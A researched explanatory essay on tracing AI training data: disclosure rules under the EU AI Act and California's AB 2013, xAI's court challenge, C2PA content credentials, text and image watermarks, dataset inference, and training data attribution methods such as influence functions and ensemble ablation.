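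The small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 applications in the study use, has an Apache 2.0 label. But its page lists 21 training data sets, and nine of them have no licence and three are share-alike. Someone deciding whether to use the model would have to open 21 more pages to discover this, and could do so only because the developers filled in a field that most leave empty.

### What the EU and California require

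Legislators have begun to make some of this documentation compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Providers must complete the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post documentation on their websites. The law applies to systems released since 2022, including free ones, and section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists 12 topics that the documentation must cover. Some security, aviation and defence systems are exempt.

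| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets | A list of large public data sets, and descriptions of public and private ones | The sources or owners of the data sets, in a "high-level summary" |
| Scraped websites | Names of crawlers, period of collection, and the top 10% of domain names | Period of collection, but no list of sites |
| Amount | Size of the data sets | Number of data points, which may be a range |
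| Rights | How far the provider met the conditions for lawful text and data mining | Whether the data include protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| Individual works | No list | No list |

The EU's list of domains is the most detailed item in either column. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that providers rank domains by the amount of data collected, and that small and medium-sized firms need to list only the top 5%. If a crawler visited two million domains, a large provider would list the top 10%, or 200,000. The list would probably include a newspaper with a big archive but not a poet's personal website. The Commission makes a recommendation about the remaining domains but does not require providers to list them.

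Being on the list would not prove much for the newspaper either, because the ranking depends on what the provider collected, and deduplication may later have removed the newspaper's copy of an article and kept a scraper's. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the template helps rights holders who want to know what kinds of content a provider used and whether it followed the rules on text and data mining. But according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the Commission's AI Office will not decide individual copyright disputes, and rights holders still have to prove in court that a provider used their work.

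An earlier version of California's bill called for a description of each data set, according to Haas (2025) in *Scouting the battlefield*. Legislators changed this to a high-level summary of the data sets after recognising that a developer's selection of data might be a business secret. Haas, a litigation lawyer, shows how little the new wording might require. A developer that bought ten data sets through a broker could perhaps name only the broker. It could also say that some of its data are protected by copyright, without identifying which. Haas expected courts to lean towards fuller disclosure because the bill's history clearly favours transparency.

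The two laws also differ in enforcement. Kieran Maynard notes on a personal blog that from 2 August 2026 the AI Office can act against a provider whose summary is missing or inadequate, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, identifies the state's general unfair competition law as the likely means of enforcement.

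### What companies have published

OpenAI's disclosure under the California law sorts the data for all its systems into a few broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also named broad groups. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) similarly reports that the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic kept close to the law's phrase "high-level summary" and left out details of particular data sets.

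In Europe, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found many of the published summaries vague, incomplete or hard to locate. Its preliminary count is 46 models with no summary. The form can be filled in properly, though. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that Hugging Face published detailed summaries, while the leading commercial firms did not.

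Part of the reason is that copyright lawsuits have given developers an incentive to say little, as Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. The Law Society of Ireland adds that an honest European summary could become evidence against a company in an American court. Mahari and colleagues observed the same reluctance three years before Orr, and also noted how much work it takes to credit so many sources.

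Nobody audits the entries, either. Maynard notes that providers supply every answer on the EU form themselves, and that a company that trained mostly on licensed data gives the same answer as one that used a single licensed data set. The summaries are of some use for broad comparisons between companies, such as which ones train on user data, but of very little use to an author checking for one book.

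Orr also objects that even a complete list of contents would leave out the decisions behind it, such as how a crawler chooses which pages to visit. Crawlers can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions, and a list of domains would show that imbalance without explaining it. This is a fair reason to ask additional questions, but someone who wants to know whether a developer used a particular work needs the list first.

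### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It posted its own short disclosure the next day and described it as revealing no trade secrets. The company feared that the state would demand more.

xAI first argues that the law takes its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. The company regards its choice of data sets as a trade secret, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argues that forced publication would destroy that value. It also argues that the law compels it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow because it does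 not define "dataset" and its list of 12 topics is not exhaustive.

On 4 March 2026 federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that, in its trade secret argument, xAI wrote only in general terms about what AI companies might wish to hide. It conceded that many of them use overlapping data sets, and it did not allege that its own were unusual in content, size or cleaning. The judge accepted that a data set could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not identified one.

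The free-speech argument came closer to succeeding. American courts let governments regulate commercial speech more freely than other speech, and the judge found that the disclosures probably count as commercial speech because they inform people who are choosing between products. One example, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), is a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it. California must still show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. On the evidence so far, the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success. He gave less weight to the argument that the law is vague, noting that xAI had used "dataset" throughout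 its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that xAI now argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect, and that California replies that the company has still not named a secret it would have to reveal. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand such information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Until it does, the law remains in force and the proceedings in the lower court are on hold.

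The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that a broad ruling on compelled speech would undermine disclosure laws in other states. Although the Knight Institute at Columbia University is a free-speech organisation, it filed a brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that the public needs more information about how AI systems are built.

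A summary as general as OpenAI's gives competitors and authors almost nothing they can use, which weakens the case that publishing it destroys a trade secret but also makes it little help to authors looking for their work. A list precise enough for an author to find one book would also be much more useful to a rival. California chose the general version when it amended the bill, so developers would not have to publish a searchable list of works even if the state won outright. An illustrator who suspects that Grok was trained on a particular drawing could learn, at best, which data sets to look in and roughly when xAI collected them.

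## Identifiers carried inside the data

An illustrator who cannot find a drawing in any published list of data sets could put an identifier in the drawing itself, so that it travels with the file. The identifier can be a signed note stored in the file or a pattern hidden in the pixels. Writers have similar options for text, and a model's developer can attach an identifier to each document so that the model learns to associate the two. Copying, editing and training affect these identifiers in different ways.

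### Signed notes in image files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and several camera makers, publishes a standard for signed notes. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls the note a manifest. A camera or program that follows the specification from C2PA creates one in these steps:

1. It writes statements about the picture, called assertions, such as the camera model and any edits.
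2. It calculates a hash of the image file and adds this as another assertion, which ties the manifest to that file.
3. It lists all the assertions, with a hash of each, in a document called a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature using a certificate that names the key's owner.
5. If possible, it gets a time-stamp from an outside service, as evidence of when the signature existed.
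6. It stores the manifest in the file or somewhere else.

An editing program that supports the standard adds a new manifest and normally keeps the old one, so the file carries a record of its history. An editor can delete some assertions, such as a location, but has to record the deletion. The specification also lets one manifest cover a collection of files, such as a folder of training data.

A valid signature shows that the owner of a particular key signed these statements and that nobody has changed them since. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that the statements can still be false. The signer does not vouch for all of them, because a manifest can include statements gathered from elsewhere, such as a caption that a user typed.

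Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that the standard did not reliably provide even this limited guarantee. They changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without a checking tool detecting the change, because the phone leaves the location out of the part of the file that it hashes. A photographer also got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checking tool still accepted the signature, while another tool rejected it. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the standard for journalism or legal evidence yet, though its January 2026 version includes some of their suggestions.

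### How often the notes survive

Anyone can remove a manifest by taking a screenshot, though forging one takes some skill. Many websites also remove manifests when they resize or convert an uploaded file. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a manifest as evidence when it is present and "silent when absent", since the file may never have had one.

The Washington Post posted a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its Content Credentials intact, on eight platforms for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube labeled the video as altered or synthetic, and users had to open the description to see the label.

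Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, measured whether platforms label AI content. In its first audit, in 2025, five platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts. In March 2026, it ran another audit with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. These figures don't measure how often the metadata survives, because a platform can read a manifest, display a label and then delete the manifest.

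Developers and platforms use different formats, which is part of the problem. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news, analysed the March results. Instagram seemed to read an ordinary, unsigned metadata field but not C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn seemed to read the manifests but not the field. Pinterest read both, but interpreted only OpenAI's manifests, not Google's.

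News sites rarely keep embedded metadata either. IPTC's *Metawatch* checks the main photographs of recent articles every month. In November 2026 it examined 7,350 images from 477 sites and found IPTC metadata in 9.9% and a C2PA manifest in 0.54%, or about 40 images. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* gives more detail for July, when only 15 of 6,845 images had a manifest. Thirteen manifests were valid, one image had changed after signing, and one certificate had expired. The signers were OpenAI (six images), IPTC itself (four), Adobe and Canva, with no camera makers among them.

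Older kinds of metadata are not much more common. IPTC's *About Metawatch* reports that 7.7% of images had a credit or copyright notice in September 2026, compared with 8% in a 2018 study by the company IMATAG. At *The Washington Post*, 31% of images had a credit in 2019, but IPTC found no embedded metadata in its 2026 sample. At *USA Today*, the share rose from 0% to 95%, so a publisher can fix the problem if it wants to. IPTC usually cannot tell whether a publisher removed the metadata or never added it.

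From January 2027, California is due to require large platforms to keep provenance data where technically feasible, according to the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). That would help people who look at pictures online, but not an illustrator whose work is in a training set. An image model learns from pixel values, so the provenance manifest doesn't become part of the model, even if the crawler collected it.

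### Fingerprints and hidden marks

A perceptual fingerprint is a short code calculated from what a picture looks like, so nobody has to add anything to the file. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest. Saving the picture in another format changes the file's hash completely but might alter only a few of these 64 digits. If the owner stored the fingerprint and the manifest in a register, a program can calculate the fingerprint of a copy that has lost its manifest, search the register for a similar fingerprint, and recover the manifest.

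Allowing for small differences also produces false matches. If a program accepted any two fingerprints that differed in at most ten of the 64 digits, and the digits were random, two unrelated pictures would match about once in 100 million comparisons. A search of a register with a billion pictures would then return about ten wrong ones. Real pictures would produce more false matches, since many have a bright sky above darker ground. Better fingerprints exist, but Young and colleagues still recommend that a person check possible matches, which requires storing thumbnails as well as fingerprints and so costs more. They consider fingerprints useful for investigators but not reliable enough for automatic verdicts shown to the public.

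Cropping, rotating or mirroring a picture can stop a simple fingerprint from matching. A correct match shows only that two pictures look alike and that somebody registered one of them. If a scraper registers a photograph before the photographer does, the register will name the scraper.

An invisible watermark changes the pixels slightly to encode a number, which can point to a manifest stored elsewhere. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a watermark holds less information than a manifest but may survive a screenshot, which the manifest does not. Young and colleagues favour combining the two, so that the watermark leads to the manifest and the signature confirms it. A watermark alone is weaker evidence, because skilled attackers can remove even the best ones or forge one on a genuine photograph to make it look synthetic.

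Some AI companies now use both watermarks and signed manifests. Mistral, for example, watermarks text or pixels and attaches a signed manifest where the file type allows, according to *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* (Williams, 2026). The marks are on by default in its Vibe app, but developers who use its models in their own products have to ask for them.

### Testing a watermark in text

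Copying a paragraph from a web page leaves the file's metadata behind, so a mark has to be in the words themselves to stay with the text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes one such mark, which the company introduced to comply with the EU's AI Act. A language model often has several equally good choices for the next word, such as "overcast" or "grey", and normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the pick. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it.

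In a simpler kind of watermark, the key and the preceding words divide all possible next words into a green half and a red half at each step, and the model favours green ones. To test a passage, a program counts the green words. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that whoever wrote the passage did not use the key. If that is true, each word has a one in two chance of being green. The p-value is the probability of getting at least as many green words as the program counted if the null hypothesis is true.

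| Words tested | Green words | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 80 | Less than one in a billion |

The share of green words is 80% each time, but longer passages give much stronger evidence. A p-value of 0.6% means that if a university tested 1,000 essays written without AI, and accused every student whose essay scored at least this high, it would wrongly accuse about six. It is not the probability that a person wrote the text.

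Editing weakens the mark quickly, because changing one word also changes the colours of the words after it. Suppose each colour depends on the two preceding words, and an editor replaces a fifth of the words at random. Only about half the original colours remain, so the expected share of green words drops from 80% to about 65%. That still gives a p-value of 0.2% for 100 words, but the p-value for 20 words is 13%, which is too weak to be useful evidence. The mark is also weak in code and factual text, where often only one word is right.

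A positive watermark test identifies the program that chose the words. Anthropic acknowledges that its test cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that the ideas or data may come from someone else. If Claude translates a newspaper article, the translation carries the full watermark, which does not identify the newspaper. A negative result does not rule out AI, because another company's model would have a different key or no text watermark. In August 2026, OpenAI was concentrating on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

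### Marks that survive training

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) tested whether a model trained on watermarked text picks up the watermark's pattern. The title compares the watermark to a radioactive tracer. An investigator feeds watermarked text to the suspect model, records the model's top prediction for the next word at each position, and counts how many of these predictions are green. The null hypothesis is that the model was never trained on watermarked text.

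Watermarked text left clear traces in models fine-tuned on it. With access to the suspect model's weights, the researchers got p-values below 0.00001 when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. Text without a watermark was hard to detect in the most realistic cases.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) applied the idea to test questions that leak into training data. The researchers had a watermarked model rephrase the questions of several benchmarks, then trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on ten billion tokens that included some of those questions. When the leak had raised a model's score on one benchmark by 5%, the watermark test gave a p-value of about 0.001. How well such tests work depends on the size of the model, the strength of the watermark and the share of the training text that carries it.

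That last condition is a serious one for most sources. A newspaper archive of 100 million tokens would be 0.001% of a training set of ten trillion tokens, 5,000 times less than the 5% in the fine-tuning experiment. The p-value is also only as good as the assumption that green predictions from an innocent model are coin tosses, and *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains how this can fail:

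- A model may repeat a green phrase that it has just read in the test passage, even if it never saw the phrase in training.
- Someone may create the watermark by writing several ordinary versions of a passage and keeping the greenest. The likeliest words in that version are then green unusually often, and an innocent model that writes in a similar way will predict many of them. Applying the watermark separately at each word avoids this.

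A newspaper could use such a mark as a source tag by having a model rephrase its articles with the newspaper's own key. Few writers would welcome the rephrasing, but it would help in the earlier case of one article on three websites. The scraper's copy would also contain the mark, so the mark would remain whichever copy was kept after deduplication. However, a positive test would not show whether the developer had licensed the article from the syndicator or taken it from the scraper.

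Inserting a meaningless code leaves the rest of the text unchanged. In *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (2024), Wei, Wang and Jia describe how a publisher can pick one random code, put it in many documents, and later compare how well a model predicts that code with how well it predicts unused random codes. If the real code ranks first among 1,000, the p-value is one in 1,000. The false-positive rate is known because the publisher chose the code at random. Wei and colleagues tested this on codes already in the training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times.

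Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, had less success with a smaller model of 1.3 billion parameters. They could not detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times. For longer sentences repeated many more times, their test picked the inserted sentence out of a pair 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Repeating a sentence also makes it an obvious target for deduplication, and a filter for nonsense could remove random codes.

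### Dataset inference

Most authors did not mark their work before it was copied. Dataset inference is meant for such cases. It compares documents the author suspects a developer used with similar ones the developer cannot have had. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues calculate several scores for how predictable each document is to the model. They use some of the documents to learn which scores separate the two groups, and the rest to test whether the suspect group is more predictable on average.

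Tests on single documents did little better than guessing when the two groups were alike, but combining many documents made the signal detectable. The researchers tried the method on parts of the Pile, a public training collection whose contents are known. The method correctly identified the parts used in training, with p-values below 0.1 and no false positives. However, a threshold of 0.1 allows a false accusation in up to one in ten tests of data that was not used in training, so a court would presumably want stronger evidence.

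The comparison group is the hardest part to get right. Suppose a newspaper compares its articles from 2022 with articles from 2026, which are too recent for an older model to have been trained on. The 2026 articles will be harder for the model to predict because they mention new people and events, even if it was never trained on anything from the newspaper. This can make the comparison misleading. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) used simple clues, such as dates in the text, to separate the groups in several published tests, and did better than the methods under test without using the model.

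A novelist's unpublished drafts avoid the problem of dates, but they are less edited than the published chapters. In *Unlocking Post-Hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) generate the comparison group with a language model and correct for the differences between real and generated text. They report few false positives, but the result depends on that correction. A random code needs no such correction because the unused codes are a fair comparison group by design.

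### Teaching a model to name its sources

A model's developer is in a much better position than an outside author, because the developer can put the source into the training text. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues first trained a model on made-up documents, each with a unique identifier, and then on answering questions and giving the identifier of a document that supported the answer. The model could learn to name the right document for facts outside the practice questions, but only if it was trained on several altered versions of each document rather than a single copy.

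In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to real text from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and scientific papers. They generated extra training examples that restated each fact in different ways and linked it to its source in both directions. This improved citation precision, the share of citations that support the answer, by up to 30.2% compared with only adding an identifier to each document. Precision was still rising when the extra text reached 16 times the length of the original, but adding that much text to a whole training set would require a great deal of computation.

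Metadata conditioning looks similar but is meant to speed up training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web address before each document for most of the training and left it out at the end. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way performed as well as an ordinary one with 33% less data. The researchers trained the model to use the addresses as a clue to the text that followed, but not to predict them, so it did not learn to cite. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared kinds of metadata in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* and found that web addresses sped up training, while topics and quality scores gave no clear benefit.

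A correct identifier does not prove that the document caused the model's answer. Suppose twelve web pages give a river's length as 300 kilometres. A model might answer correctly and cite the seventh page, which supports the figure, but it would have given the same answer if that page had never been in the training set. It might also have guessed the citation from the topic. If half of the pages about rivers come from one encyclopedia, a model that always names the encyclopedia will be right half the time. The model can only repeat the tags it was given, so if deduplication kept a scraper's copy of an article instead of the original, the model will learn to credit the scraper.

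Detecting that a model used a source also doesn't measure how much the source contributed. In the watermark table, 16 green words in 20 and 80 in 100 are equally strong patterns, but their p-values differ by a factor of about ten million. A newspaper with a million articles to test could get much stronger evidence than a poet with one book, even if the poems had affected the model more. Clinic C could hide a mark in its two records and prove that they are in the health office's table, but removing them would leave the average stay at five days.

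## Tracing a trained model's output to its training data

The health office can easily recalculate an average without one clinic's records. Training also combines records by arithmetic, but it repeats the arithmetic many times, and each round starts from the result of the previous one.

### Training as repeated aggregation

Suppose the office trains a very simple model, a single number used as the predicted stay for every patient. The program starts with a guess of 0 days. At each step it subtracts the guess from each patient's stay, averages the six differences, and adds half of that average to the guess.

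The first errors are the stays themselves: 2, 6, 4, 8, 5 and 5. Their average is 5, so the guess rises to 2.5. The second errors are −0.5, 3.5, 1.5, 5.5, 2.5 and 2.5, which average 2.5, so the guess rises to 3.75. After a few more steps it is very close to 5.

Each step is an aggregation, so the new guess does not show which clinics moved it. Clinic B's records also affect how much clinic C's records contribute at later steps. Without clinic B's records, the first step would have raised the guess to 2.25, and each of clinic C's records would have had an error of 2.75 at the second step instead of 2.5.

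Large models learn in the same way, but with far more numbers. The program measures the model's error on an example with a score called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small increase in each weight. It averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient

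The learning rate sets the size of the step. In the clinics' model it is one half.

### A record of every update

A program could save the separate contributions at each step instead of discarding them. *ProvQML* (Akinwale and Lee, 2026) describes a database engine that does this for simple models, which it trains by running SQL queries. For every training example and every step, the engine stores the model's prediction, the example's gradient and the combined gradient.

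In their example, a bank analyst trains a logistic regression to predict loan approvals. The model multiplies each fact about a customer by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A manager suspects that approvals favour one racial group. Race has the smallest of the model's six weights, but that does not explain what produced the weights, so the analyst looks at individual customers.

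The first customer's six values, including an age of 46 and an occupation code of 1,760, add up to 1,833. Every weight starts at 0.01, so the weighted total is 18.33 and the model gives a probability of almost exactly 1. The bank approved this loan, so the error is only about one in 100 million. Multiplying it by the customer's age gives a contribution of −0.0000005 to the gradient for age. The contributions of all the customers add up to 288, which moves the age weight from 0.01 to −0.47 in one step. After 100 steps, the age weight is 15.45. The first customer had almost no effect on the first step but could matter later, once other customers have moved the weights and the prediction is further from 1.

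The lineage of any final weight includes every example at every step. Akinwale and Lee calculate that a straightforward version of their method would need memory proportional to the number of examples times the number of steps. Their engine keeps only the training data and the latest step in memory, but the full record still grows with each step. For a bicycle-rental dataset with three features, it grows by 52,000 entries per step and reaches 5.2 million after 100 steps. Recording lineage also made training up to five times slower. A spam filter with 57 features took 273 seconds to train instead of 54. On a larger web-spam collection, seven machines could process only a quarter of the data for 100 steps.

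The engine supports five kinds of model, all with one weight per feature, and Akinwale and Lee leave neural networks to future work. In a network with a billion weights, the gradient of each example has a billion numbers, so saving the gradients for a million examples would take about two petabytes at two bytes per number. A million documents is a tiny part of a language model's training data.

Even a complete record would not directly measure influence. Suppose the health office logs how much each clinic moves the guess at every step. After 100 steps, the logged contributions total −15 days for clinic A, 18.3 for clinic B and 1.7 for clinic C, which add up to the final guess of 5. After 200 steps, the totals are −31.7, 35 and 1.7, although the guess has not changed. Once the guess reaches 5, clinic A's short stays pull it down at every step and clinic B's long stays push it up by the same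 amount, so their totals keep growing in opposite directions. Yet removing a clinic changes the average by at most half a day. Adding up the contributions would therefore not be a reliable way to find influential examples without retraining, which Akinwale and Lee suggest analysts could do using their records.

### Leaving one example out

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples affected a model's output. This effect is usually defined by the leave-one-out test, which retrains the model without the example, keeps everything else the same, and compares the outputs. The random numbers used in training must also stay the same, because otherwise two runs on identical data can produce different models. The test needs one extra training run for each example or source, which takes far too much computation for a large model trained on millions of documents.

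Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics to neural networks in 2017. They describe what would happen if one training example counted very slightly more than the others. For a training example *z* and a test output *t*, the formula is

influence(*z*, *t*) ≈ −∇L(*t*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(*z*)

- ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It shows which weights the example pushes on, and how hard.
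- H, the Hessian, is a table of how the gradients of the whole training set change as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the push into an estimate of how far the weights would move before the other examples balanced it.
- ∇L(*t*) is the gradient of the loss on the test output, which shows how much each of those movements matters for that output. The sign ᵀ turns it on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number.
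- The minus sign is there because training moves against the gradient. A negative result means that giving the example more weight would lower the loss on the output, so the example supports it.

To estimate the effect of removing the example, one reverses the sign and divides by the number of training examples.

In the clinics' one-number model, the last two terms are enough to estimate how the guess would move. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for a patient is the guess minus the stay. Record 4 has a stay of eight days, so its gradient is 5 − 8 = −3. Dividing by six gives an estimated change of −0.5, which would lower the guess to 4.5, while the true average without record 4 is 4.4. The gradients for clinic B's two records add up to −2, which gives an estimated change of −0.33, while the true change is −0.5. This estimate is worse because the formula is meant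 for tiny changes, and clinic B supplied a third of the data.

For a network with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so practical methods approximate H and compress the gradients. The formula also assumes that training has continued until the examples' pushes balance, but developers often stop training a large model before then.

Gradient tracing does not use H. TracIn, introduced by Pruthi and colleagues in 2020, uses versions of the model saved at different stages of training. For each version, it multiplies the gradient of the training example by the gradient of the output and weights the result by the learning rate, then adds up the results. An example gets a high score if learning from it tended to improve the model on that output. This method follows the actual course of training, but it has the same weakness as the clinics' log, because it still counts updates that cancel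 each other out.

Some methods start from the output instead. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to make a generated text more likely and another to make it less likely. The method then ranks training examples by how much each example's loss differs between the two copies.

### Checking the estimates

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well attribution scores predict the effect of retraining a model on different subsets of its training data. Researchers pick many random subsets and train a new model on each. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of its examples. The LDS is the correlation between these sums and the retrained models' results on the output being traced. Perfect predictions would give an LDS of 1, and random attribution scores would give 0.

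Checking an attribution method requires so many models that it is hard to do at the size where people would want to use the method. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) presents a tool with low enough overhead to run on fairly large models. During training, it saves a compressed gradient for each example and a tag for the example's source file, whereas most attribution tools go through the training data again after training. Traceprop added 2.6% to the time needed to fine-tune a model with one billion parameters, compared with 10.7% for the best setting of LogIX, an existing tool. With 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%.

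Measuring the LDS took hundreds of training runs, so Nautiyal could do it only for a very small language model. On that model, Traceprop and LogIX effectively tied, at 0.641 and 0.639. On a model with 160 million parameters, no method's results were distinguishable from noise. Gradient attribution was no better than simpler measures, such as the size of an example's gradient, in tests of finding planted examples or wrong labels. The timing runs at one billion parameters were short, at 200 steps of eight examples each. Traceprop makes attribution scores easier to compute for larger models, but their accuracy at that size is unknown.

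Other recent results on language models are mixed. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Tyler Chang and colleagues searched more than 160 billion tokens for examples that had influenced a model with eight billion parameters. Their gradient method was better than a keyword search at finding examples that raised the probability of the model's answer, but the keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled test of influence functions on pretraining data, found that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study. Those without it may have ranked highly because they resembled the output in some other way that often occurs together with that property.

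*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effect of removing or reweighting data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to redundant examples and to distracting ones. Scoring each token separately and combining only the highest scores gave better results. These methods can suggest where a developer should look, but their scores are not yet accurate enough to base payments on.

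### Matching text

OLMoTrace, a tool that Ai2 released in 2025, searches the training data of Ai2's models for passages that match parts of a model's answer word for word. The search takes seconds, even with trillions of tokens, and the user can read the original documents. This makes the tool useful for checking a quotation or spotting copied text.

A passage that matches a model's output did not necessarily cause it. In the earlier example of twelve web pages that give a river's length, a model's answer might use the same phrase as one of them. The tool would find only that page, even if the model had learned just as much from each of the twelve. The tool can also miss causes that share no words with the output. In the experiments on subliminal learning, lists of numbers led a model to name owls as its favourite animal, but a search for "owls" would not have found those lists.

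### A model with removable sources

In "Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable" (*Nature Communications*, August 2026), Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT describe a way to remove a source's influence from a trained model exactly, without retraining. A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it in stages. Dai and Gifford built theirs as an ensemble, which averages the predictions of a group of smaller models at every stage. Each smaller model is trained on a different selection of the data, so switching off every one that was trained on a source removes all of that source's influence.

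Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, an earlier version of the work, explain how to do this with few parts. Each source goes to the same number of parts, but no two sources go to the same combination. Four parts are enough for six sources:

| Source | Parts that learn from it | Parts left after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
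| 4 | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| 5 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| 6 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |

Removing source 1 leaves parts 3 and 4, which together were trained on all the other sources. Most of the ensembles in the earlier version had 22 parts. Each source was used in 11 of them, and there are 705,432 ways to choose those 11.

The researchers generated an image, then generated it again from the same random noise with each source removed in turn. A source could be one picture, all of an artist's works or all the photographs of one person. The researchers called the largest difference between the original and any new version the counterfactual radius. If the radius is small, no single source had much effect on the image.

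MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. By standard measures, their images were about as good as those from 24 ordinary diffusion models trained on the same data. The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same proportion. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay.

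To test whether the ensembles caused the effect, the researchers also trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale, retraining without the removed data. The radius still shrank. It also shrank when they kept the removed fraction of the data constant, when they fixed the number of passes through the data, and when they used models that follow text prompts. Four measures of similarity all showed the decay.

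Switching off parts of an ensemble leaves a smaller ensemble than retraining without the source would. The smaller ensemble would probably produce a somewhat different image even if the source had no influence, so this method should make sources look more important than they are. But averaging many models might weaken the influence of any one source, which is why the check with separately trained models is important. That check was small, so the evidence from the largest collections comes from ensembles alone.

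The earlier version also shows why similarity is a poor guide to causes. With 8,192 handwritten digits in the training set, Dai and Gifford found training images that were very close to some generated ones, yet removing them made no visible difference to those generated images. In a model that drew digits in pure black and white, with its data grouped into 190 sources, only 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever source was removed. Changes too small to notice were more common.

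### Dilution

An average shows how the influence of one item can fade as the amount of data grows. If one of ten values is 20 and the other nine average 10, the mean is 11, and removing the 20 lowers it by 1. If there are a million values and the others still average 10, removing the 20 lowers the mean by only 0.00001.

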